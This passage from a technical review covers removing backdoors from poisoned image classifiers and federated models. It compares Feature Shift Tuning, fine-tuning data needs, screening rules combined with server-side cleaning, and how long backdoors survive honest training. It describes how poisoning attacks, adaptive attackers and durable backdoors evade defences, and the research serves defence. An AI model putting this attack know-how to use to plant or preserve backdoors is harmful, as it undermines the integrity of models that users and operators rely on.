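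The plots are fairly weak evidence by themselves. They cover one attack at two rates, and t-SNE distorts distances, so a gap in the plot may not exist in the original features. A better test is whether forcing the features to change removes the backdoor.

### Giving the model a new head

Training the extractor with the original head frozen didn't change the features enough, probably because the old head only works well when the features stay close to their original values. Min and colleagues therefore replaced the head's weights with random numbers and tried two ways of continuing the training.

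The first method, FT-init, trained all the layers, including the new head. On average, 53% of the attacks still worked at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, compared with 74% after plain fine-tuning. The results varied widely. For the patch trigger, the attack success rate fell to 17% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only to 79% at 0.5%. Plots of the blended attack showed the triggered images still mixed in with the target class. Because the new head is also trained, it can adapt to the old features, so the extractor doesn't have to change much.

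In the second, FE-tuning, they froze the random head and trained only the extractor. A frozen random head ties each class to a new, arbitrary direction in feature space, so the extractor has to move the features of every class to match. Moving the target class's features apparently doesn't move the triggered images with them, because the plots showed the two clearly separated afterwards. The average attack success rate fell to 15%. The label-consistent attack remained the most successful, at 65% for a poisoning rate of 1%. Clean accuracy dropped by almost three points because the random head was never fitted to the data.

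Comparing the two methods supports the diagnosis better than the plots do, because both start from the same random head and the one that forces the extractor to change more removes more of the backdoor.

### Feature Shift Tuning

Their main proposal, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), tries to get the effect of the frozen head without its cost in accuracy. It also starts from a random head and trains all the layers, but it adds a penalty that pushes the head away from its original position:

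$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x),\,y\big)\Big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2$$

Here $\phi_\theta(x)$ is the extractor's output for a clean image $x$ with label $y$, $w$ is the head during cleaning, and $w^{\text{ori}}$ is the head of the backdoored model. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the inner product of the new and old heads, which is large when they point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. The constant $\alpha$, which Min and colleagues set to 0.2 for CIFAR-10, sets the weight of this penalty.

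Without the constraint, the optimiser could lower the penalty indefinitely by pointing $w$ away from $w^{\text{ori}}$ and making it longer and longer. After every step, FST therefore rescales $w$ to the length of the original head, which leaves only its direction free. At a fixed length $C$,

$$\lVert w - w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2^2 = 2C^2 - 2\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle$$

so minimising the inner product is the same as maximising the distance between the two heads.

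The gradient of the penalty with respect to $w$ is the constant $\alpha\,w^{\text{ori}}$, so the penalty keeps pushing the head however low the clean loss gets. It affects the extractor only indirectly, by moving the head to a place where the old features no longer classify well, and the classification loss then changes the extractor to fit the new head. Min and colleagues would have liked to push the triggered features directly, but computing those requires the trigger, so they used the original head as a stand-in.

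The table gives averages over the eight models with poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

| Method | Average attack success | Highest attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 90% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Head only | 91% | 100% | 94.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74% | 100% | 92.6% |
| New head, all layers trained (FT-init) | 53% | 96% | 93.6% |
| New frozen head, extractor trained (FE-tuning) | 15% | 65% | 91.8% |
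| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.4% | 1.7% | 93.3% |

FST needed 10 passes through the clean data, while the two simpler variants each needed 100. It also removed an attack that other researchers had designed to keep triggered features close to clean ones, which made the attack a direct test of the diagnosis. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, FST cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 1.4%.

When Min and colleagues cut the clean data to 0.1% of the training set (50 images, or about five per class), the overall attack success rate stayed below 2%. Fifty images can be enough because the penalty moves the head, and the images are needed only to keep the model classifying correctly as the head changes.

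The loss of accuracy depended on the model. It averaged about one point across all the CIFAR-10 tests and on the traffic signs, but one traffic-sign model with a patch backdoor fell from 98.9% to 94.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Min and colleagues started from a larger, pre-trained network, and FST reduced its accuracy from 85.2% to 79.7%. Moving the head away from a good position discards some of what the model learned in pre-training. They list this as a limitation, along with the need for a clean dataset.

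FST's success also depends on which layers are treated as the head. In tests on VGG19, which ends in several linear layers, FST failed to remove the backdoor when the penalty was applied only to the last of these layers, but succeeded when it was applied to all of them.

### A backdoor that needed half a million clean images

In the same year, *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) gave a very different estimate of how much clean data a defender needs. Its backdoor has a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs, so an attacker with the triggers can choose which wrong class the model predicts. Poisoning 2,000 images, or 0.16% of the dataset, gave an average attack success rate of 80.1% across all classes.

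Fine-tuning on 1% of the clean data, about 12,800 images, lowered the attack success rate only to 70.3% for the model with 2,000 poisoned images. Defences were stopped if they reduced clean accuracy by more than two points. Fine-tuning had even less effect on models with more poisoned images. With 8,000, the rate went from 95.7% to 95.5%. This runs against the trend that Min and colleagues found, but all of these poisoning rates are below 1%, where they too saw plain fine-tuning fail. The model with 2,000 poisoned images may simply have learned the backdoor less firmly.

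Schneider and colleagues then gave the defender more data until fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely within the two-point limit. This took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images.

Most of the gap between 50 images and half a million comes from the difference in method. FST forces the head's weights to change, whereas Schneider and colleagues used fine-tuning with weight decay, which does not. The two papers roughly agree on plain fine-tuning, which failed in both with 1% or 2% of the clean data.

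Schneider and colleagues also used lower learning rates, 0.0005 in the first test and 0.001 in the second, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for plain fine-tuning in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Smaller steps change the weights less in the same number of passes, so the defender needs more data to make progress.

Backdoors are also harder to remove from an ImageNet model. The 12,800 images used for fine-tuning include only about 13 for each of the 1,000 classes, and the network classifies only about 68% of clean images correctly. Fine-tuning aggressively on so few examples would soon lower clean accuracy by the two points allowed. Schneider and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened roughly linearly as they allowed more loss of clean accuracy.

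The last difference is that the backdoor targets every class, with triggers that share features between similar classes. It therefore probably occupies much more of the model than a backdoor with one target class does. Schneider and colleagues tested four other defences, so whether FST would remove it is unknown. The 40% figure is best read as the share of the data that gentle fine-tuning needed against one unusually broad backdoor. A single server is unlikely to have that much, although the clients of a federation might have it between them.

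### Why separate and mixed backdoors both survive

Two explanations for why backdoors survive clean training seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues argue that the backdoor is nearly perpendicular to the clean task, while Min and colleagues argue that its features are mixed with clean ones.

Both can be right, because fine-tuning can fail in two ways. A backdoor that is separate from the clean task survives because training on clean examples does not change the weights it depends on. If the defender also changes the model in another way, for instance by replacing the head or pruning units that are barely active on clean data, the backdoor can be removed with little loss of clean accuracy, since the clean task hardly uses those weights.

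Clean training acts to keep the features that a mixed backdoor shares with the target class, because the model needs them to recognise that class. Pushing triggered inputs out of the class tends to push genuine members out as well. The defender must either accept lower clean accuracy or rebuild the features, as FST does.

Zhang and colleagues' results broadly fit this account. The patch backdoor, whose gradient was at an angle of 79° to the clean one, had its success rate fall to 1.5% after fine-pruning and 0.9% after neural attention distillation. The attack triggered by combinations of ordinary image content, with an angle of 43°, still succeeded 91% and 94% of the time after the same defenses. But two attacks with angles of 72° and 73° also succeeded at least 96% of the time after neural attention distillation, so the angle is a poor predictor for any single attack.

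The angle compares gradients over all the weights, while the plots show only the features just before the head. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of the blended attack from 10% to 1%, the angle barely changed, from 73° to 74°. Over the same range, the features in Min and colleagues' plots went from separate to mixed. A backdoor can evidently have nearly perpendicular gradients and mixed features, and both problems then hinder plain fine-tuning.

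### Later tests of Feature Shift Tuning

The 2023 experiments by Min and colleagues used small image classifiers and known attacks. Later tests consistently show that plain fine-tuning is unreliable, but their results conflict on the role of the poisoning rate and on how well FST works.

The 10% threshold did not hold in experiments by Wei and colleagues, where plain fine-tuning left the blended backdoor almost intact at that poisoning rate. Their fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy only slightly, so it was probably gentler than in the 2023 experiments. A high poisoning rate seems to make a backdoor removable without guaranteeing that a given run of fine-tuning will remove it.

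Wei and colleagues' own method, Distance-Driven Detoxification, is similar to FST in that it moves the last layer as far as possible from its original weights while keeping their norm fixed. The main difference is that it penalizes the clean loss only when that loss rises above a set limit. The method reduced the blended backdoor's success rate from 99.9% to 0.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Wei and colleagues report that it stayed effective at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. Two groups have now found that pushing the last layer away from its original weights works much better than relying on the clean loss to move it.

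*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports less encouraging results for FST, tested against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate. After FST, five attacks had success rates below 3%, three between 13% and 27%, and four above 50%. The blended attack still succeeded 100% of the time, although Min and colleagues had reduced its success rate to 3% with the same dataset, type of network and poisoning rate. Oddly, FST removed the attack designed to mix its features with clean ones, leaving a success rate of 1.2%.

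The 2025 test gave the defender 1% of the training data, half as much as in the original experiments but still ten times the 50 images that had been enough before. The blended model's clean accuracy fell by one point in the later test and by two in the earlier one, so the cleaning may have changed the model less. That can't fully explain why the backdoor survived, because another model lost almost three points and its backdoor still worked 99.99% of the time.

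The ranking of methods also changed. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, left an average attack success rate of 5% across the twelve attacks, compared with 31% for FST and 43% for plain fine-tuning. In the 2023 comparison, FST had left 0.5% and sharpness-aware fine-tuning 22%, but Min and colleagues had to write a simplified version of sharpness-aware fine-tuning because its code was not yet public. Each method did worse when a different group ran it, so a defender should not rely on the figures in either paper.

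The choice of clean data may account for some of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that fine-tuning methods are highly sensitive to the quality of this data. Images the model had not seen in training sometimes helped, especially when plain fine-tuning was used against the blended attack, possibly because unfamiliar images move the weights further.

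Two papers report better results for FST. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) found it the strongest of three fine-tuning defences. It reduced the success rate of every earlier attack tested to below 10%, but the paper's new attack still succeeded between 31% and 100% of the time. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) applied FST to two attacks that leave the labels correct, and the attack success rates were 0.4% and 1.7% afterwards.

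Song and colleagues also measured accuracy by class. Overall clean accuracy fell by 0.4 and 0.8 points in their two tests, but the worst-affected class lost 2.0 and 2.8 points. These losses are small, but they show that cleaning can reduce accuracy in one class by several times the overall drop. The way they chose the model also favoured FST. They picked the most accurate cleaned version with an attack success rate of at most 10%, which a real defender could not do.

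## How the strength and number of accepted malicious updates affect cleaning

The poisoning-rate experiments trained each model on a fixed dataset, and cleaning began only after training ended. In a federation, malicious clients strengthen a backdoor whenever the server accepts their updates, and honest clients may weaken it in every round. The balance between these effects determines how strong the backdoor is when cleaning starts.

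### A toy model of accumulation and decay

As an illustration, treat the strength of the backdoor as a single number, $B$, measured in malicious updates. If $m$ of the $n$ clients in every round are malicious, averaging adds $m/n$ of a malicious update to the global model. Assume that honest training also erases a fixed fraction $r$ of whatever backdoor was there at the start of the round. Then

$$B_{t+1} = (1-r)\,B_t + \frac{m}{n}$$

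The backdoor stops growing when each round erases as much as it adds. Setting $rB = m/n$ gives the strength at which it settles:

$$B^* = \frac{m}{nr}$$

With one malicious client among 20, the backdoor's strength settles at the equivalent of 5 malicious updates if $r$ is 0.01 and 0.5 if $r$ is 0.1. After the attacker leaves, only erasure continues, so the strength halves in about 69 rounds if $r$ is 0.01 and about 7 if $r$ is 0.1.

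Suppose the backdoor works as long as $B$ is above 0.25. At the lower erasure rate, $B$ takes about 300 rounds to fall from 5 to this threshold. At the higher rate, it starts at only 0.5 and takes about 7 rounds. Reducing $r$ tenfold therefore makes the backdoor last more than 40 times as long, because the backdoor grows stronger and then fades more slowly.

The number of malicious clients has less effect on how long the backdoor lasts. Doubling it doubles $B^*$, but honest training needs only one more half-life to remove the difference. The number can still matter a great deal for a single cleaning at the server. If $r$ is 0.01, one malicious client builds a backdoor of strength 5 and two build one of strength 10. A fine-tuning run that removes 96% of either would reduce the first to strength 0.2, which is too weak to work, and the second to 0.4, which still works.

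Real malicious clients don't add the same amount every round. Once the model assigns triggered inputs to the target class, further training on them produces small gradients, so a real backdoor may level off sooner than the toy one. The value of $r$ also varies with how honest clients train and which weights carry the backdoor.

### Cleaning at the server after one to eight attackers

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, of which 1, 2, 4 or 8 were malicious. The server had 500 or 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning (1% or 4% of the training set). Even the larger set was slightly smaller than the average client's dataset. They counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate ended below 50%, a lenient standard.

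The cleaning method started from super-fine-tuning, which other researchers had developed for centrally trained models. Super-fine-tuning trains the model on clean examples with the ordinary loss while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. High peaks in the first phase are meant to remove the backdoor, and lower peaks in the second phase let the model recover its accuracy.

In federated models, the first phase of super-fine-tuning often made the weights useless. Each training step is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, so if a large step lands where the loss is steeper, the next step is even larger, and the weights soon grow out of control. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that super-fine-tuning may be very sensitive to its settings, or that federated training produces a differently shaped loss, but they did not establish which.

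Their repair was gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient $g$ that is longer than a limit $c$ and keeps its direction:

$$g' = g \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of length 50 would move the weights by 5, but clipping it to a length of 1 reduces the change to 0.1. The learning rate can therefore stay high without one bad step causing a series of larger ones. The best clipping limit depended mainly on the number of clean images, so a defender would not have to search for a new limit in every situation.

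Clipped super-fine-tuning succeeded by itself in only one of eight tests. In a revised version of the paper, an attacker who knew about the cleaning step needed only one malicious client among 20 to keep the attack success rate at 87% after cleaning. Cleaning worked better when the server had also limited the updates it accepted during training.

The server can limit the strength of malicious updates by norm bounding, which means shortening every update that exceeds a set length before averaging. With 20 clients, one client can then move the global model by at most a twentieth of that length per round, but eight malicious clients pushing in the same direction can move it eight times as far. Norm bounding is compatible with secure aggregation because clients can prove cryptographically that their updates are within the limit.

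The first version of the paper gives these attack success rates for norm bounding followed by cleaning, with the patch trigger from *BadNets*:

| Malicious clients out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cleaning with 2,000 images | 17% | 40% | 68% | 84% |
| After cleaning with 500 images | 20% | 48% | 39% | 20% |

With 2,000 images, more of the backdoor survived cleaning each time the number of attackers increased. A defender could hardly have predicted this from the attack success rate before cleaning. In the revised version, norm bounding without cleaning left a rate of 90% with one malicious client and nearly 100% with eight. A backdoor can keep getting stronger after the rate nears 100%, but the difference appears only when someone tries to remove it.

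With 500 images, the backdoor planted by eight clients was no harder to remove than the one planted by a single client. Cleaning with so few images also reduced clean accuracy more. Both results may have the same cause, since fine-tuning that damages the clean task can damage the backdoor too. The evidence that more attackers make cleaning harder is limited to four results with one amount of clean data.

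### Krum and other ways of screening updates

Krum instead limits attackers by using only one update, the one with the smallest total distance to its nearest neighbours. With 20 clients, of which up to 8 are assumed to be malicious, Krum counts the 10 nearest neighbours. If it selects a malicious update, that update enters the global model at full strength, rather than at the one-twentieth weight it would have in an average. But a malicious update usually has to lie close to the honest ones to be selected.

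In the revised version, Fenaux and colleagues tested Krum against malicious clients that knew the defence and saw every honest update before sending their own. Against Krum alone, one such client achieved an attack success rate of 97%. When the server added clipped super-fine-tuning, eight such clients could not keep the rate above 50%, and it ended at 27%. Clean accuracy was then 76%, compared with 80% for Krum alone and 85% with no defence.

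They combined the same cleaning method with several other rules. Median-of-means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages for each weight. Multi-Metrics scores updates by three measures of distance and keeps the 30% that look most typical. FLAME groups updates by direction, shortens the longest updates, and adds noise.

| Rule during training | Malicious clients needed to defeat the rule alone | Needed once the server also cleans | Attack success after cleaning | Clean accuracy after cleaning |
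|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |

Fenaux and colleagues call the top three combinations undefeated, which is true under their 50% standard, but an attack success rate of 36% still means that the trigger works more than one time in three. Against simpler attacks that did not adapt to the defence, the same three combinations usually left a rate of 3% to 4%, which is probably close to the rate for a model without a backdoor.

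The researchers fine-tuned for 100 passes and looked for the most accurate version of the model whose attack success rate was below 50%. In every test of the top three combinations, this was the most accurate version after the first 10 passes. A defender who couldn't measure the attack success rate could therefore have chosen when to stop by measuring clean accuracy alone.

### The window between two thresholds

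Fenaux and colleagues explain these results by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. They define the deviation $\delta$ as the distance between the expected average honest update and the expected average malicious update in a round:

$$\delta = \Big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\big[\bar u_{\text{honest}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}\big] \Big\rVert_2$$

Malicious updates that deviate strongly are easier to recognise as outliers, and rules that limit each client's influence shrink large updates. The argument is that these defences stop every attack above some threshold $\delta_1$. Fine-tuning is weaker against large changes to the model, because undoing them takes many steps and puts clean accuracy at risk. Small changes take few steps to undo, so fine-tuning removes every backdoor below some threshold $\delta_2$.

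If screening stops every attack with a deviation above 3 and fine-tuning removes every attack with a deviation below 2, an attack with a deviation of 2.5 survives both. If fine-tuning can handle deviations of up to 4, the two defences together stop every attack. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that this is true for some pairs of defences, where the limit of what fine-tuning can remove, $\delta_2$, is at least as high as the limit of what screening lets through, $\delta_1$.

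Their theory treats $\delta_2$ as a property of the cleaning method, although the norm-bounding results suggest that it also depends on the number of attackers. The deviation describes updates in a single round, while fine-tuning has to undo everything that accepted updates have built up over many rounds. The toy model can supply the missing step. Suppose each malicious update contributes a strength of $\delta$, so that the backdoor settles at $m\delta/(nr)$, and suppose fine-tuning can remove a total strength of up to $K$. Cleaning then succeeds only if

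$$\delta \le \delta_2 = \frac{nrK}{m}$$

Doubling the number of malicious clients, $m$, halves $\delta_2$. Norm bounding limits each update to the same size regardless of $m$, so once $m is large enough, $\delta_2$ falls below that limit and leaves a window between the two. This would produce the pattern seen with 2,000 images, where cleaning worked against one or two malicious clients but not against four or eight.

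### Exceptions and untested assumptions

The propositions in *Hammer and Anvil* are informal arguments that thresholds exist. They give no way to calculate those thresholds, so a server cannot tell in advance whether some attacks would get past both of its defences.

Screening seems to get better as malicious updates get larger, but Krum is an exception. Dao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against malicious clients that sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. The attack success rate was 76%, compared with 5% when malicious clients sent updates of ordinary size over many rounds. The enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum scored them well. On handwritten characters, Krum did block the enlarged updates. Fenaux and colleagues found a similar case when they combined Krum with cleaning. Of the simpler attacks they tried, three ended with success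 rates of about 4%, but one that replaces the global model with a large update ended at 22%.

The first version of the paper also reports a fine-tuning result that is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Cleaning alone removed the replacement attack, which counts as large under the theory, but failed against an attack that counts as small. How firmly a backdoor is embedded evidently depends on more than distance from the honest average, perhaps on which weights carry it.

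No particular combination of screening rule and cleaning method is guaranteed to stop every attack. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack against a screening rule is also the best attack against that rule combined with cleaning, so they tuned their attacks to the rule alone. That argument supports their results only if those attacks were the best possible, and for some rules they came from a numerical search that may have stopped before finding the best one. A better attack could still defeat the three combinations that withstood their tests.

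The main tests also split the data evenly among the clients. The first version tried an uneven split only with Krum, and the revised version tried it with all three successful combinations. With eight malicious clients and an uneven split, attack success rates after cleaning were 13% for FLAME, 20% for Krum and 38% for Multi-Metrics. These rates were about the same as with the even split, and clean accuracy was 70% to 74%. The server was still assumed to have clean images from the same overall distribution as the clients' data, which may be hard to arrange when the clients differ.

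### Fewer attackers and lower poisoning rates

More malicious clients made the backdoor harder to remove in the norm-bounding tests with 2,000 images, but Min and colleagues found that a higher poisoning rate made backdoors easier to remove. These results are compatible because the number of malicious clients and the poisoning rate are different variables.

Min and colleagues varied how many training images carried the trigger. Most of their backdoors worked well even at the lowest poisoning rates, and the rate seems mainly to have affected whether the model kept triggered images separate from the target class. Fenaux and colleagues instead varied how many malicious clients sent updates that strengthened the backdoor while honest clients' updates weakened it. Because norm bounding limited the size of each update, one malicious client may have built a weaker backdoor than eight.

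The cleaning methods also differed. Min and colleagues concentrated on fine-tuning that preserved clean accuracy, while clipped super-fine-tuning uses high learning rates. These higher rates may change features that lower rates leave in place, which would make mixed features less of an obstacle to cleaning.

Removing one malicious client from a real federation would weaken the push towards the backdoor, which should make cleaning easier, but it would also lower the overall poisoning rate, which could make cleaning harder. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the number of malicious clients fixed and vary the share of poisoned images that each one uses. More poisoning can make cleaning harder even without a federation, since the backdoor that Schneider and colleagues planted in ImageNet models became harder to remove by fine-tuning as they added poisoned images. A low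 poisoning rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor will be easy or hard to remove.

### Continued honest training as a form of cleaning

If training continues after the attackers have left, each honest round can clean the model a little more. Researchers usually measure a backdoor's durability by its lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack for which its success rate stays above 50%.

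In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) planted an ordinary backdoor in a next-word prediction model. Its success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. A backdoor held in weights that honest clients seldom change stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. Their explanation is that honest updates can overwrite a malicious change only by altering the same weights.

In their experiments, accepting more malicious updates also made an ordinary backdoor last longer. It lasted 17 rounds when the attacker had taken part in 40 rounds, and 78 when the attacker had taken part in 80 with the same trigger phrase. In the toy model, doubling the length of an attack adds at most one half-life to the backdoor's lifespan, so the increase would imply a half-life of at least 61 rounds. A half-life that long is compatible with a success rate that collapses within 24 rounds, because a small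 loss of strength can disable a backdoor that is only just strong enough to work.

In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, how long a backdoor lasted depended heavily on how the server combined updates. A fixed-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10 lasted 263 rounds under plain averaging, but only 6 when the server took the median of each weight's updates and 20 when it discarded the extremes before averaging. Neither rule kept the backdoor out, however. Its peak success rate was above 90% under both, compared with 71% under plain averaging.

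The server's learning rate may explain part of this. It multiplies the combined update before the server adds it to the global model. If $s$ is the server's learning rate, the toy model becomes

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + s\left(\frac{m}{n} - rB_t\right)$$

The settled strength is still $m/(nr)$, because $s$ scales the addition and the erasure equally. But with $s = 0.1$, the backdoor takes roughly ten times as long to build up and to fade. Dao and colleagues likewise found that a higher server learning rate made the fixed-trigger attack succeed sooner and the model forget it sooner. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

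However, robust rules do not always speed up forgetting. On handwritten characters, the backdoor lasted 48 rounds under plain averaging but 156 under a rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. On CIFAR-10, the same rule shortened the backdoor's lifespan to 70 rounds.

### How honest clients' settings change the erasure rate

Lachnit and Karame (2025) in effect studied the size of $r$ in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*. In their main experiments, 10 of 100 clients trained in each round on CIFAR-10, and a tenth of all clients were malicious. The attack lasted 200 rounds, followed by 4,000 rounds of honest training. They varied the honest clients' settings and let the attackers choose different ones. For each honest setting, they recorded the longest backdoor lifespan any attacker setting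 achieved.

| Change to honest training | Reduction in the longest lifespan, across four attacks |
|---|---|
| Learning rate raised from 0.05 to 0.5 | 87% to 100% |
| Passes through local data raised from 2 to 20 | More than 91% |
| Batch size reduced from 128 to 32 | More than 70% |
| Weight decay raised from 0.0001 to 0.001 | 62% to 100% |

All four changes would also make weight decay shrink unused weights more in each round. The fraction removed is roughly the learning rate times the decay setting times the number of local training steps, and more passes or smaller batches mean more steps. In the toy traffic-sign detector, only weight decay shrank the trigger weight. But three of the changes also make honest clients change all their weights more, so the results do not show that weight decay was responsible.

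The tenfold increase in weight decay lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points for three of the attacks but by up to 6.2 for the fourth. Choosing several settings together shortened the lifespan of one of the strongest attacks by 98.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. That is a large gain for a defence that needs no clean data at the server and no inspection of individual updates. However, in a regression across the experiments, the settings accounted for only about 17% of the variation in lifespan.

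Lachnit and Karame also found that the original experiments for that strong attack had sharply reduced the honest clients' learning rate just as the attack began. When they kept the rate constant, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. Published lifespans therefore depend partly on the learning rate researchers chose for honest clients, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

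### Backdoors that fade at two speeds

*STAIN-FL* (2026) compared continuous and occasional attacks under plain averaging. After the continuous attack, the backdoor's success rate settled below 25% within 53 rounds, but after the occasional attack this took 250 rounds. A single erasure rate cannot explain these results, because in the toy model the continuous attack would have left a stronger backdoor that lasted longer.

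A better model would let different parts of the backdoor fade at different speeds. Suppose 80% of its strength is in weights that honest clients change often, with $r = 0.1$, and 20% is in weights they seldom change, with $r = 0.01$. The share that remains after $t$ rounds is

$$0.8 \times 0.9^{t} + 0.2 \times 0.99^{t}$$

After 30 rounds, 18% of the backdoor remains, about four-fifths of it in the seldom-changed weights. After another 70 rounds, 7% still remains. The success rates of the backdoors in *STAIN-FL* similarly fell quickly while they were above 40%, but could then persist at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. One never settled below 20% in 919 rounds of honest training. A defender who extrapolated from the first few dozen rounds would expect the backdoor to disappear much sooner than it does.

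Some newer backdoors hardly fade after the attack ends. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the attackers after 400 rounds in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. Ordinary backdoors then declined gradually, while their new one kept working for more than 1,000 rounds. *SPA* (2025) reports another backdoor that stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack, although most of the older backdoors in the same test faded quickly.

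Honest training might not remove such a backdoor before the model is retired. Wang and colleagues suggest that the server keep old versions of the global model so that it can undo a client's contributions if the client later turns out to be malicious. They report encouraging preliminary results, but a large federation would need a lot of storage to keep the models and a lot of computation to redo the work.

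## What a single client achieves by fine-tuning its own copy

A client that distrusts the global model can train a private copy on its own examples, as many clients already do for personalisation, instead of waiting for hundreds of rounds of honest training. Qin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether this also removes a backdoor. Plain fine-tuning gave clients no protection, but keeping part of the model private or replacing its head gave them a good deal.

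### Fifty passes with no effect

Qin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients and used a version of FEMNIST with 200 writers as clients. Training lasted 1,000 rounds, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each. One client was malicious and joined every tenth round, the average rate under random selection. It could alter its data but not its training procedure.

The experiments used four triggers: a small patch, a cartoon pattern blended into the image, a faint wave across the whole image, and unusual real images, such as photographs of one airline's planes. For the first three, the malicious client put the trigger on half of its images.

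One study compared six personalisation methods in 600 experiments. Clients share every weight of the global model in four of the methods, including plain fine-tuning and Ditto, which keeps a personal model close to the global one. In the other two, FedRep and FedBN, clients keep some layers private.

Plain fine-tuning normally lasted two or three passes and gave no protection. Extending it to 5, 10, 20 and 50 passes did not change the attack success rate in a small network with two convolutional layers, using CIFAR-10 and the blended trigger. The longer runs covered only that trigger and network, so 50 passes might have removed a different backdoor.

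### Too few clean images or too few poisoned ones

Qin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. First, a client has far fewer clean examples than a defender with a central dataset. Second, only 275 of the 50,000 training images (0.55%) carried the trigger, and Min and colleagues found plain fine-tuning ineffective at poisoning rates in this range.

A shortage of images probably doesn't explain the client's weaker result by itself. An average client in the CIFAR-10 test had about 500 images. Karim and colleagues succeeded with about as many, in about 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Qin and colleagues list the same learning rate for fine-tuning, and fifty passes over 500 images in batches of 32 take about 800 steps, so the client trained for longer on a similar amount of data and achieved less.

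The two sets of 500 images were probably not equally useful, however. *BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided data among clients by the same method and just as unevenly, and most clients ended up with two or three dominant classes and few or no images from the others. A client that has only images of cats and ships can't do much to correct how the model classifies trucks. The shortage is more serious on FEMNIST, where a writer has about 130 training images on average, or roughly two for each of the 62 characters.

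The low poisoning rate fits the result better. But Min and colleagues trained on pooled data, so their experiments can't show that the poisoning rate caused the result in the federation.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the amount of clean data and the poisoning rate independently. One malicious client among 100 can't poison more than about 1% of all the images, so the experiment would need more malicious clients. With ten in every run, the overall poisoning rate is 0.5% if each poisons 5% of its images and 10% if each poisons all of them. The experimenter would fine-tune the global model from each run on 500 clean images and, separately, on 5,000, with the same mix of classes and the same number of steps.

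If fine-tuning fails because the client has too few clean images, 5,000 images should remove both backdoors and 500 should remove neither. If it fails because of the poisoning rate, 500 images should be enough to remove the backdoor planted at 10%, and 5,000 should still fail to remove the one planted at 0.5%. The number of training steps has to stay fixed because a pass over 5,000 images takes ten times as many steps as a pass over 500, and the extra training could remove the backdoor by itself.

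### Why a private head helps

In FedRep, all clients share the feature extractor, but each keeps its own head. A selected client freezes the extractor and trains its head, then freezes the head and trains the extractor. It sends the server only the change in the extractor. Qin and colleagues found that FedRep kept the success rate below 20% for the blended attack and below 10% for the other attacks.

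The extractor had still learned the trigger. In a plot of the features of images from the malicious client and four honest ones, most of the triggered images formed a single cluster. But an honest client's head trains only on that client's clean images, so it never learns to assign the cluster to the target class.

In the traffic-sign example with separate features, the malicious and honest clients share an extractor that places a stop sign with a sticker at $(-3, 6)$. The malicious client's head has a weight of $a = 1$ on the first feature and $b = 2$ on the sticker, so the sign scores 9 and the model calls it a speed-limit sign. The honest client has no stickers in its data, so training leaves its $b$ near its random starting value. If that value is 0.1 and $a$ is 1, the sign scores −2.4, and the model correctly calls it a stop sign.

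In *Bad-PFL*, Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether the backdoor remains in the shared layers, which a plot can't prove. They froze the shared layers of attacked models and trained only the private ones for 15 steps on a mixture of clean and triggered images. The attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. In unattacked models, the same training left the rate at around 10%, so it had not simply created a new backdoor. The shared layers of the attacked models already contained most of the backdoor, and the private layers were keeping it inactive.

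The number of layers a client keeps private also matters. Ye and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an 11-layer network. When clients shared six layers instead of seven, the success rates of ordinary attacks fell by more than 40%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 1%. Sharing even fewer layers reduced accuracy considerably, because clients learned less from one another.

### Private normalisation layers

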